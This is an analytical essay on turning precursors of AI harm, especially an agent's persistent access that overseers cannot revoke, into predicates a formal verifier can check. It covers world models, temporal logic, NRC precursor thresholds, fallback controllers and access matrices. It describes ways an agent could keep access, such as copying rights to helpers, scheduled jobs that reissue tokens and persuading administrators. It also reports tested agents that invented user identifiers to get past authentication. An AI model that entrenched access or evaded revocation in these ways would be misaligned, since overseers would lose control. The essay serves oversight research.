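# Turning "gaining persistent access" and other precursors of AI harm into checkable predicates

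## Safety guarantees that rest on a world model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it for decades on processors, communication protocols and control software. Some AI safety researchers now propose using it on AI agents, which are AI systems that act on computers or in the physical world to carry out tasks. Before an agent acts, a verifier would check its plan against a mathematical model of the world.

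This works only if a computer can evaluate every condition in the specification. "Causes no long-term harm" is very hard to write as such a condition. A specification may instead forbid a precursor, a condition that arises before the harm and that a verifier can check while people can still prevent the harm. One precursor is persistent access, in which an agent gains access to a computer system and its overseers cannot take that access away. A verifier can check this only if "cannot take away" is defined as a predicate, a condition that is definitely true or false of some mathematical object, and there is more than one reasonable way to define it.

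### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. It starts from a weakness of testing, which can find unsafe behaviours but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system would instead come with a proof of safety, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can audit. Producing this guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

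Their formal definition gives each component a type. Write S for the set of states of the world, A for the agent's possible actions and O for the observations it can receive. A policy π is the agent's rule of conduct, which turns the history of observations and actions so far into a probability distribution over the next action. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. A world model is then a function

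m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where Δ(X) stands for the probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) for the sets that one can form from members of X. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of distributions over what the agent observes and which state comes next.

The set of distributions represents what the modeller doesn't know. Suppose an agent asks a server for an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder in. If the modeller knows that the server grants 90% of requests, the set holds one distribution. If the modeller knows only that the rate is between 70% and 95%, the set holds every distribution in that range. If the answer depends on an administrator whose behaviour nobody can quantify, the set can include both a distribution in which approval is certain and one in which refusal is certain. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this last approach for human behaviour,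 since an accurate model of a person would be about as hard to build and understand as an advanced AI system. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

The safety specification is a function ψ that takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a score between 0 and 1. A typical score is the lowest probability, over all the distributions that the model allows, that the agent never uses its token after the task has ended. The verifier is an algorithm that takes the same two inputs and computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It outputs a set of values, such as all the numbers from 0.97 to 1. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the whole set falls inside a range that people have declared permissible. If the score must be at least 0.99, an output of 0.97 to 1 fails, even if the true score is 0.995.

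Such a guarantee holds only relative to m and ψ. If the real server behaves in a way that m excludes, or if ψ scores something other than what people meant, the agent may do damage even though the proof is valid. The definition therefore also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

Some specifications need no world model. "Never print the token in a reply" relates the agent's inputs to its outputs, so a verifier can check it by analysing the agent's program alone. "Nobody can use the token once the task is over" concerns outcomes, which also depend on the server. The same request to delete the token invalidates it on one server and does nothing on another that keeps a cached copy, and a verifier needs a description of the server to tell the two cases apart. Dalrymple and colleagues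 ask only that the description be detailed enough to express the specification in question. They consider it within reach to build a machine that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

### States, traces and labels

A state gives a value to every variable that the model tracks at one moment: which tokens exist, when each expires, whether the task is still running. A trace is a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, that the system could pass through. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in a single state. Three are enough for one token:

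- *valid*: the server would accept the token now
- *done*: the task has ended
- *used*: someone is using the token at this step

The labelling function L connects the two levels by mapping each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. Everything the verifier proves about tokens depends on these labels. If an agent receives a token, uses it, finishes its task and uses the token again, and an administrator then revokes the token, the labels along the trace are {valid}, {valid, used}, {valid, done}, {valid, done, used}, {done}.

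Much of the translation from informal concept to formal predicate happens in L, where it is easy to overlook. For example, someone has to decide whether an unexpired token counts as valid when its account is suspended. Two teams that write identical formulas but decide this differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same server.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a safety property for an agent's plan as a formula over atomic propositions that the plan's trace either satisfies or does not. Because a plan is a finite list of actions, they evaluate the formula on a finite trace, so "always" means "until the plan ends". Unless the modeller extends the trace, the check does not cover an access token that remains valid afterwards.

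### Operators for time and probability

Temporal logic adds operators that connect what is true at different moments. In the table, one step lasts an hour. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Operator | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G (done → ¬used) | At every moment from now on, if the task has ended, nobody is using the token. |
| Eventually | F ¬valid | Now or at some later moment, the token is not valid. |
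| Always, time-bounded | G≤24 ¬used | Nobody uses the token now or in the next 24 hours. |
| Eventually, time-bounded | F≤10 ¬valid | Within 10 hours the token stops being valid. |
| Probability bound | P≤0.01 ( F≤24 (done ∧ used) ) | The probability that someone uses the token after the task has ended, within the next 24 hours, is at most 1 in 100. |

The bounds matter in practice because a token that expires in a hundred years satisfies F ¬valid. Both unbounded operators, "eventually" and "always", can be defined using "until". *Probabilistic Model-Checking of Quantum Protocols* explains *a* U *b* as meaning that *a* holds continuously from the current state until eventually *b* becomes true. "Eventually *b*" is the case where *a* is trivially true, and "always *b*" means that "not *b*" never happens.

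The last row is written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Programs called probabilistic model checkers evaluate such formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of this work. For example, researchers have checked that a server responds within a second in at least 98% of cases. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives one distribution for each state and action. Newer "uncertain" versions allow a set of distributions, as the guaranteed safe AI definition does.

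For example, suppose a token remains after the task has ended, and the modeller knows only that the chance of someone using it in any hour is between 0.1% and 0.2%. The verifier assumes the worst case, 0.2%. The probability of at least one use over 24 hours is then 1 − 0.998²⁴, or about 0.047, so the formula in the last row is false. It would be false even at 0.1%, which gives about 0.024. If the token expires four hours after the task ends, the worst-case probability falls to 1 − 0.998⁴, or about 0.008, and the formula is true.

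### Three kinds of predicate

A verifier has to examine different things depending on the kind of object the predicate describes. For example, "the token is valid now" is a state predicate, so the verifier applies L to the current state and checks whether the result contains *valid*.

"Someone used the token after the task ended" is a trace predicate, F (done ∧ used). It cannot be checked from the current state alone, because a server may look the same whether or not the late use occurred. The verifier needs the whole trace, or a model that stores the relevant history in its state.

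"The holder of the token can always obtain another" is a strategic predicate. It describes what the parties can bring about from a state, whether or not they ever do so. Formally, the holder has a strategy that guarantees G F valid whatever the other parties do, meaning that at every moment the holder has a valid token or will have one later. To evaluate this, the verifier must treat the situation as a game and search both sides' options. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe model checkers for such games, including those with chance events, and give an attacker and a defender in a secure network as a typical pair of players.

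Two servers can have the same values for the state and trace predicates but differ on the strategic one. On each server, an agent holds one valid token and has never used it after a task. On one of them, the agent also has permission to issue new tokens, and no administrator can withdraw that permission. Deleting the agent's token on each server would therefore lock it out of only the other one, even though the token's status and usage log are the same on both. When people informally describe access that overseers "cannot take away", they seem to mean something about what people are able to do, so a state or trace predicate is at best a proxy for it.

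### Soundness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if every policy it certifies satisfies the specification in the model, and complete if it certifies every policy that does. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidate policies violate the specification. A verifier that rejects all 40, along with 20 policies that satisfy the specification, is sound but incomplete. If it instead rejects 30 of the violating policies and nothing else, it is complete but unsound, because it certifies the other 10.

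The same holds for probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues call a bound sound when the true probability of failure is no higher than the value the verifier reports. Suppose the true probability is 0.004 and the verifier reports a bound of 0.009. The verifier correctly accepts the policy if the limit is 0.01, but rejects it if the limit is 0.005, even though the policy complies with both.

Verifiers usually give up completeness so that they can finish. The standard way to do this is to use a sound over-approximation, which is a simplified model or predicate that includes every real case of concern and perhaps some harmless ones. For example, a token that expires after 60 minutes passes through 61 states, counting down from 60 to 0, where it stays. A simplified model can merge the 60 live states into one. At each minute, a live token in this model either stays live or expires, and an expired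 token stays expired. Every real trace has a counterpart in the model, but the model also allows traces that no real token follows, such as one in which the token never expires. A verifier can use this two-state model to prove that an expired token never becomes valid again, and the proof also holds for the real token. It cannot use the model to prove that the token expires within 60 minutes, even though the real token does.

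Strategic predicates need more care, because it matters whose options the simplification expands. Adding moves for the token's holder makes the verdict more conservative, but adding them for the administrator makes it less conservative, since the verifier may count a way of ending access that people don't have.

### What exists in late 2026

No published system yet does for a general-purpose AI agent what the 2024 proposal describes. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on agents built on large language models and found none that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software-engineering task may take hundreds. Programs that check each action as it happens are more developed, but they give guarantees only over short horizons. When agents handled customer transactions, such checks stopped up to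 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents looked for other unsafe routes, and some invented user identifiers to get past authentication. These results come from a single study, and the reviewers give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

They regard specification as the bottleneck. On a benchmark for translating plain English into a formal planning language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time and the right meaning 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better, but the gap between its two figures is worrying because it shows that a formula can pass every automatic check of its form and still specify the wrong thing.

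Verification of ordinary software has advanced much faster. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that proved the full functional correctness of a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal in 11.4 hours, with recorded model costs of $466.99. Its inputs were the library's top-level contracts and a set of trusted mathematical facts. A Google DeepMind team then worked on Signal's compiled code, using agents that wrote 5.3 million lines of proof to match the binary's instructions to a formal model of the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete, but The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that it covers only parts of the protocol, and quotes one of the researchers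 as seeing "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

In both projects the "world" is a programming language or a processor, whose behaviour engineers have already documented. A company's network, with its administrators, backups and forgotten accounts, has no comparable documentation. One response is to learn the model from data, but learned models that a verifier can analyse are still a vision in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), though one with encouraging partial results. After reviewing 163 works, Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model that predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on, because errors in state, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

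The largest public effort to build the whole apparatus, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Nine teams received funding for applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of these, a project to analyse automated business processes with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

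ARIA then cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand because, according to an interview it published that November (ARIA, 2025), many of the capabilities the strand would have funded now seemed likely to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, moves the strand's £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems, let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end, and invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would verify or attack security-critical components.

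The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people will need to audit these most carefully.

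## What makes a state a precursor of a later harm

A specification that forbids a precursor protects people only if the precursor has the right relation to the harm. If an agent can cause the harm without the precursor ever becoming true, a proof that the precursor never becomes true is worth little. Write H for the harm and P for the predicate that is supposed to come before it. P should meet four conditions:

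- Coverage: every path in the model that reaches H first passes through a state in which P is true.
- Lead time: on each of these paths, P becomes true at least d steps before H, where d is the time that people need to respond.
- Preventability: when P first becomes true, the overseers still have a fallback that keeps H from happening, whatever the agent does.
- Specificity: few harmless paths pass through P.

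In temporal logic, coverage means that no path satisfies ¬P U H, in which P stays false until H becomes true. If P has coverage, then forbidding P rules out H in the model, but it may also rule out much harmless behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues call such predicates conservative because they are sufficient but not necessary for safety. An extreme example is requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world.

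### An example with eight states

Suppose an agent has an hour to repair a company's server, and the harm is the permanent loss of the company's customer records.

| State | What is true | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| *working* | The agent has a token that expires within the hour. | *admin*, *finished* |
| *admin* | The agent also has administrator rights until the token expires. | *entrenched*, *fast wipe*, *finished* |
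| *entrenched* | The agent has created an account that the overseers cannot remove. | *nightly report*, *slow wipe* |
| *nightly report* | The agent uses that account only to produce a report each night. | none |
| *slow wipe* | The agent is using that account to delete the records and backups. | *lost* |
| *fast wipe* | The agent is using its temporary rights to delete the records and backups. | *lost* |
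| *finished* | The token has expired and the agent has no access. | none |
| *lost* | The records and all backups are gone. | none |

Before each of the agent's steps, the overseers may take the backups offline. This saves the records unless a wipe has already begun.

Let P be "the agent has an account that the overseers cannot remove", which is true in *entrenched*, *nightly report* and *slow wipe*. On the path through *slow wipe*, P becomes true two steps before the loss, while the overseers can still take the backups offline. But P is never true on the path from *admin* through *fast wipe* to *lost*. The company could therefore lose everything within the hour even if a verifier correctly proved that the agent never gains persistent access.

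There are two obvious ways to widen P so that it covers this path:

| Predicate | Coverage | Shortest lead time | Preventable | Harmless paths caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irremovable account | No | 2 steps, where P applies | Yes, where P applies | 1 of 3 |
| Irremovable account, or a wipe has begun | Yes | 1 step | Not on the *fast wipe* path | 1 of 3 |
| Irremovable account, or administrator rights | Yes | 2 steps | Yes | 2 of 3 |

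Only the last and widest predicate gives the overseers time to act on every path, but it also stops more harmless runs. Counting paths understates this increase because some paths are much more common than others. If 300 of every 1,000 harmless runs use administrator rights briefly and another 5 set up the nightly report, the original predicate stops 5 runs and the widest one stops 305.

Preventability needs particular care when the precursor is persistent access. Once the agent has access that nobody can revoke, overseers need another way to prevent the harm, such as disconnecting the backups. A verifier that checks plans in advance is in a better position than a monitor that detects the account a day later, because the verifier can reject the step that would make P true.

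### Event lists, separating sets and probability thresholds

The simplest way to define a precursor is to list the events that count as one. For an agent, the list might include creating an account, copying a key and scheduling a job. A program can compare such a list with a log without a world model, but nothing guarantees that the list is complete.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme to study accident precursors since 1979, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. It set up the programme after an expert review recommended analysing precursors in 1978 and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down the following year. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. Reviewers first compare each report from a power plant with a list of events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube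 or the failure of two or more control rods to insert. The list dates from 1988 and has changed since, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). One entry includes any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage, so the commission evidently doesn't expect the named events to cover everything.

Plant reports do not capture every precursor. In 2024, nuclear plants filed 165 reports, which the screening list narrowed to 24 events for analysis. Nine of those proved to be precursors. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records a tenth, the failure of an emergency diesel generator at the Waterford plant, which came from an inspection finding because the plant had issued no report on it.

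A separating set is a set of states between the present and H that every path to H must enter. It has coverage by definition, and a computer can check whether a set is separating by deleting its states and searching for any remaining path to H. In the example, the search still reaches *lost* through *fast wipe* if we delete the three states with an irremovable account, but it finds no path to *lost* if we delete *admin* instead.

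A model usually has many separating sets. The state *working* is one by itself, but forbidding it means never starting the agent. The two wipe states together are another, but by then it is too late for the fallback to work. A designer wants the latest separating set from which the fallback still works, which in this example is *admin*.

The remaining option is to make P true in every state from which the probability of reaching H is at least some threshold θ. Suppose past runs suggest that the agent goes from *admin* to *entrenched* in 2% of cases and to *fast wipe* in 0.01%, and from *entrenched* to *slow wipe* in 1%. The probability of losing the records is then 0.01 from *entrenched*, and 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0003 from *admin*. A threshold of 0.001 makes *entrenched* a precursor but not *admin*, and a threshold of 0.0002 includes both. Some paths may still reach H without first passing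 through a state where P is true, but the probability of reaching H from any state where P is false is below θ.

The NRC applies a threshold of this kind to the events that remain after its first screening, with damage to the reactor core as H. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two calculations. If equipment was degraded but nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An increase of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, makes the condition a precursor. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of offsite power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. The threshold is then either 10⁻⁶ or the plant's own probability of core damage after an unrecoverable loss of both feedwater and the condenser that removes its heat, whichever is higher. Precursors of at least 10⁻⁴ are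 called "important" and those of at least 10⁻³ "significant".

One in a million is therefore only the minimum threshold for disturbances, and a plant's threshold can be higher. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford led to an automatic shutdown, and NRC analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million. The event was not a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of offsite power at a South Texas reactor that July was a precursor at only 4 in a million, because the threshold there is lower. The higher thresholds are meant to screen out routine shutdowns.

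Whether degraded equipment counts as a precursor also depends on how long it is out of service. The NRC counted a 92-day outage of a high-pressure emergency cooling system at Browns Ferry as a precursor, but not an outage of about four hours in the same type of system at Hatch. Its predicate for degraded equipment is therefore a trace predicate.

A threshold also lets us rank precursors, which a bare list or separating set does not. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two account for about 65% of the total risk.

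This method would be hard to transfer to AI agents. The NRC has a risk model for each plant and decades of reports to improve it with, whereas an agent's overseers may have only a few months of logs from a version they have since replaced. An agent, unlike a valve, can also choose when to fail. The probabilities in the example assume that the agent will keep behaving as it has. If a cautious verifier instead assumes the worst choice at every step, the probability of losing the records is 1 from *working*, *admin* and *entrenched* alike, so the threshold no longer separates them. For an agent that might be working against its overseers, a separating set seems the safer basis for defining precursors.

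### The case for short horizons

Precursors are attractive partly because errors in a world model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with at least that probability. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.99 over 10 steps, 0.90 over 100 and 0.37 over 1,000.

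This assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the bound is 1 − nε, which is still 0.99 over 10 steps but 0 over 1,000. Both are lower bounds, since an error in the model need not lead to harm. But ε may grow. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations that nobody has seen before, so an error rate measured in the first week of use may be too low by the tenth week.

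They suggest deploying a system for a fixed period. Unless it then passes verification again, it must stop operating or move to a safe mode. Short periods also make each verification easier.

Dividing a long run into short periods makes it safer only if people catch errors between periods. Otherwise, a hundred periods of 10 steps, each safe with probability 0.99, are all safe with probability 0.37, the same as one run of 1,000 steps. Between periods, people can compare the actual state with the predicted one, correct the model, and use the fallback if P has become true. If they catch 99 of every 100 errors before any harm results, the probability of an uncaught error in one period falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the probability of getting through all 100 periods without one rises to 0.99.

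The lead time d limits the time between checks. P may become true just after a check, so the wait for the next check plus the time the fallback takes must fit within d steps, and the fallback must still work at the end of that wait. In the example d is 2, so checking every 10 steps is too infrequent.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. Switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the situation to a safe state. Ammann has pointed to the black-box simplex architecture, which builds the whole check around such a backup. It pairs an advanced controller, which here would be the AI agent, with a simpler baseline controller. The verifier checks only that the system stays recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it to safety, and does not try to show that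 everything the agent does is safe.

The check covers at least the next two steps. The agent continues if its next two actions would leave the system in a recoverable state. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over at the next step, while recovery is still possible. In the example, the baseline controller takes the backups offline, and every state is recoverable except *lost* and the two wipes. If the agent in *working* plans to gain administrator rights and then start a wipe, the baseline controller takes over in *admin*. The agent may still use administrator rights for repairs or set up the nightly report, so this design stops both harmful paths without blocking any harmless ones.

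It does so by checking what the agent is about to do as well as the current state. Someone must also prove that the baseline controller can recover from every state labelled recoverable, and that the system then stays safe. That is also a long-horizon claim, but it is about a simple controller with one job, and offline backups stay offline until someone reconnects them.

### What could support a claim of coverage

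People turn to precursors because they can't predict the distant future. But coverage requires that every path to H, however long, pass through P. It is unclear how anyone could know this without tracing those paths, which takes the same long-range prediction that precursors were meant to avoid.

A verifier can work backwards from the harm. It has to identify the states that are close to the harm, but it doesn't have to predict how the agent might reach them from the current state. If P is true in every state from which H can follow in exactly d steps, then on any path of at least d steps to H, P is true d steps before H. In the example, the states two steps from *lost* are *admin* and *entrenched*, so a predicate that is true in both has coverage with a lead time of two. For a lead time of one, the verifier only needs to show that no action in a state where P is false leads directly to H.

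For some harms, it is realistic to prove that the harm cannot happen without a particular earlier state. If the storage software refuses every deletion request that lacks a valid credential, then nobody can ever delete records through that software without one. An engineer can prove this from the code, without forecasting anything. But the proof covers only the routes included in the engineer's model of the system. A fire in the data centre could destroy the records without anyone having a credential, and so could an administrator whom the agent has persuaded to discard old disks.

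Nobody can list the states two steps before a harm such as humanity permanently losing control of AI systems, so investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as the record of incidents and near misses. They can check how many of these passed through P, and a second channel, like the inspections that found the Waterford generator, gives some idea of how many the record misses. But a record of small incidents may be a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened.

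People can also search for bypasses. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to generate counterexamples to a draft specification. A single bypass refutes coverage, as *fast wipe* does in the example, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence for coverage, especially if the agent is better at finding bypasses than the searchers are. If such a search is the only evidence, people who rely on the guarantee should be told that it assumes coverage.

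### Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann on open domains

Some critics think this problem undermines the whole approach outside narrow technical settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, describes himself as a supporter of formal verification. But in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that even with a world model and a safety specification, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example was a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

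Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. She argued that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. They would not need to simulate a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be sound.

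Her argument treats entry into a cell by this route as a precursor and claims that it covers every infection, since it assumes that every infection begins this way. Biologists can examine that claim, which is much smaller than a complete theory of what harms people and narrower than the guarantee that Hatfield-Dodds was criticising. The check covers infection but not every harm that a synthesis machine could cause, because a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin could harm people without infecting anyone.

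Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also does not think it suits problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to work for systems such as power grids and supply chains, and thinks that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection.

In a comment in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, or build sound over-approximations that are tight enough to be useful. He liked the idea of monitoring systems as they run, but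 thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee.

The point about monitoring seems wrong. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor can check whether the model's assumptions still hold. His complaint about feasibility and necessity is harder to answer, and Ammann's concessions partly support it. Agents that work in natural language and deal with individual people are among those overseers most want guarantees for.

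Persistent access falls between the two kinds of domain. Software checks whether a token is valid, and engineers can model software. But people also grant access, and an agent with a convincing email may get a new account from an administrator who has just deleted its old one. If the model of the system lets the administrator grant any request, a verifier will find that almost every agent with an email account can regain access. A more useful result requires justifying a limit on what administrators will do, the kind of claim Hatfield-Dodds doubts anyone can establish.

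## Describing access in a world model, and defining persistence by the artifacts present

Security engineers already have a definition of persistence, written with human attackers in mind. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Its Persistence category covers the techniques attackers use to stay in a system despite restarts, new passwords and "other interruptions that could cut off their access". In January 2026 the category listed 23 techniques, ranging from creating an account to altering a machine's firmware.

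A verifier can't evaluate this definition, partly because it describes a goal. Persistence is one of ATT&CK's "tactics", and MITRE describes a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action. An attacker may use a stolen password to get into a server for the first time or to keep access to it, and the state of the server can be the same in both cases. A predicate has to replace the reason with something the model records.

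### What the definition leaves open

Anyone who turns MITRE's sentence into a predicate has to answer six questions:

- Whose access is it? An AI agent may run as several copies, start helper programs or give a key to another agent. If the predicate follows only one running program, an agent can escape it by handing over the key.
- What is the access to? The Aerospace Corporation's *Persistence*, which adapts the category to spacecraft, specifies the ability to send commands to the spacecraft or run code on it. MITRE's own version for industrial control systems is broader, and includes changes that let attackers secure their "ongoing activity".
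- Who is trying to end it? A restart may be routine, while an administrator who changes a password may be trying to remove the attacker. The definition names no opponent, so it doesn't specify what the opponent knows or can do.
- How long must it last? The definition sets no minimum.
- Which interruptions must it survive? On ESXi, a system for running virtual machines, a reboot erases changes to most files but leaves installed software bundles in place. An attacker's change can therefore survive a new password but not a reboot. One of the 23 techniques stops the machine from shutting down at all, so the access never has to survive the interruption.
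- Does authorisation matter? The word "adversary" settles this in advance for human attackers. An AI agent usually has permission to do some things and not others, and an administrator's nightly job survives restarts just as well as an intruder's.

The predicate for persistent access depends on which interruptions the access must survive. An agent that has memorised a password has persistent access if the only interruption is a restart, but not if the interruptions include a change of password.

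### Persistence of memory, tasks and authority

AI researchers also use the word "persistence" for things that have little to do with access. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish six kinds:

| What persists | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | A chatbot keeps track of a conversation over several turns. |
| Task | An agent pauses a job and resumes it the next day. |
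| Episodic memory | An agent remembers what it observed in earlier sessions. |
| Skill | An agent saves a program that worked and runs it again. |
| Environment | A simulated world keeps changing while the agent is not looking. |
| Authority | An agent keeps a credential or permission after the original interaction. |

Only the last is persistent access in the relevant sense. Zhu and Cai argue that a lasting permission carries a different kind of risk from a lasting memory. A scheduled agent that can repeatedly change live systems may keep doing so after the rules change, or when its work affects people nobody considered at the start.

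An agent's memory and authority can each persist without the other. An agent may remember everything about a server after an administrator has closed its account and changed every password, but it no longer has the authority to log in. Conversely, if an administrator erases the agent's memory but overlooks a token in a shared folder, the agent's next session can find the token and log in. A memory or skill belongs in an access predicate only if it contains a credential or some other means of getting in.

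The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "persistence" in another sense, for an AI system's ability to continue operating despite attempts to shut it down. An agent can persist in this sense without access to any other system, for example on a disconnected machine. Its access can also continue after it stops running, if it leaves a key behind for another program to use.

### The access matrix

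Computer scientists have had a simple mathematical description of access since the early 1970s. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes a system by its objects, the domains that may act on them, and a matrix with a row for each domain and a column for each object. An object is anything that needs protection, such as a file or a terminal. A domain, which later writers usually call a "subject", is a context with its own powers, such as a user's account or a program. The entry R(d, x) is the set of rights that domain d has over object x.

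Subjects are also objects, so one can have rights over another. Here an administrator owns a server and controls an agent, and a helper program has no rights yet:

| | Server | Agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | owner | control | |
| Agent | log in, with copy flag | | |
| Helper | | | |

Lampson gives rules for changing the entries. A subject with control over another can remove any right from the other's row. A subject can copy a right to any subject if its own copy of the right carries a copy flag. The owner of an object can give any subject any right over it.

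These rules are enough to produce a simple case of access that outlasts its removal. The agent copies "log in" to the helper, and the administrator then deletes the agent's right. The helper can still log in, and the administrator can't use the first rule against the helper without controlling it.

Lampson offers a further rule that would solve this problem by letting an object's owner remove other subjects' rights over it. He considered it unresolved whether owners should have this power, though most systems gave it to them. His version exempts subjects with "protected" access, so that one owner can defend access against another. The exemption was meant to stop a program under test from shutting out the debugger examining it. But if the agent were also an owner of the server, it could give the helper protected access, and then none of the four rules would let the administrator remove the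 helper's right to log in.

A system can store the matrix by row, so that each subject has a list of what it may do, or by column, so that each object has a list of who may use it. The choice affects how easily an administrator can find leftover access. If the server keeps the list, the administrator can see there everyone who may log in. If subjects hold their own keys, the administrator has to look everywhere a subject could have put one.

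### What a state has to record

The matrix describes rights at one moment. It has no clock and no programs that will run tomorrow, so a model of persistent access needs more variables:

| Element | What the state records |
|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | Who can act, and what they can act on |
| Rights | The entry R(d, x) for each subject and object |
| Credentials | For each key or token, the right it gives, where it is, and when it expires |
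| Processes | Which programs are running, and for which subject |
| Scheduled jobs | What each job does, when it next runs, and with whose rights |
| Delegations | Who passed which right to whom, until when, and whether the recipient may pass it on |
| Grants | What people have authorised, for whom, and until when |

Rights and grants need separate entries because a machine may allow something that nobody currently authorises. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe tokens that remain after the consent for them has ended, and argue that agents usually have no way to detect this. Of the 435 works they reviewed on agents that keep information between sessions, only 72 dealt with the authority behind that information. In their own scheme, every stored item has one field for its content and another for the authority under which the agent may act on it.

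Even with these variables, "the agent has access" can mean at least three things. The agent holds a right if the right is in its row of the matrix. It can use the right if some action available to it now would make the server do what the right allows. It can regain the right if, after losing the use of it, some sequence of the agent's actions would restore that use without a new grant from anyone.

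An agent with a suspended account may still hold the right to log in but be unable to use it. An agent that has copied someone else's token can log in without holding that right, since many servers accept a token from whoever presents it. Whether an agent holds a right and whether it can use that right are both state predicates, which a verifier can check easily. Whether an agent can regain a right is a strategic predicate and much harder to check. For access matrices with unrestricted rules, no algorithm can answer such questions in every case.

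### A token, a job and a key

A small example separates these meanings. Suppose an agent has been repairing a server, and three objects remain:

- T, a token that gives access to the server for an hour
- J, a scheduled job on the server that issues a new T whenever the old one has expired or disappeared
- K, a key on a second machine, with which the agent can recreate J

Once someone deletes K, nothing recreates it. The agent can't copy K or get in by any other route.

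T, J and K are all access artifacts, meaning stored objects that give access or can restore it. What the agent can do depends on which of them remain:

| Artifacts left | Can the agent use its access now? | Can it regain access after losing T? |
|---|---|---|
| T, J and K | Yes | Yes |
| T only | Yes, for up to an hour | No |
| J only | Not until J next runs | Yes |
| K only | No | Yes, by recreating J |
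| None | No | No |

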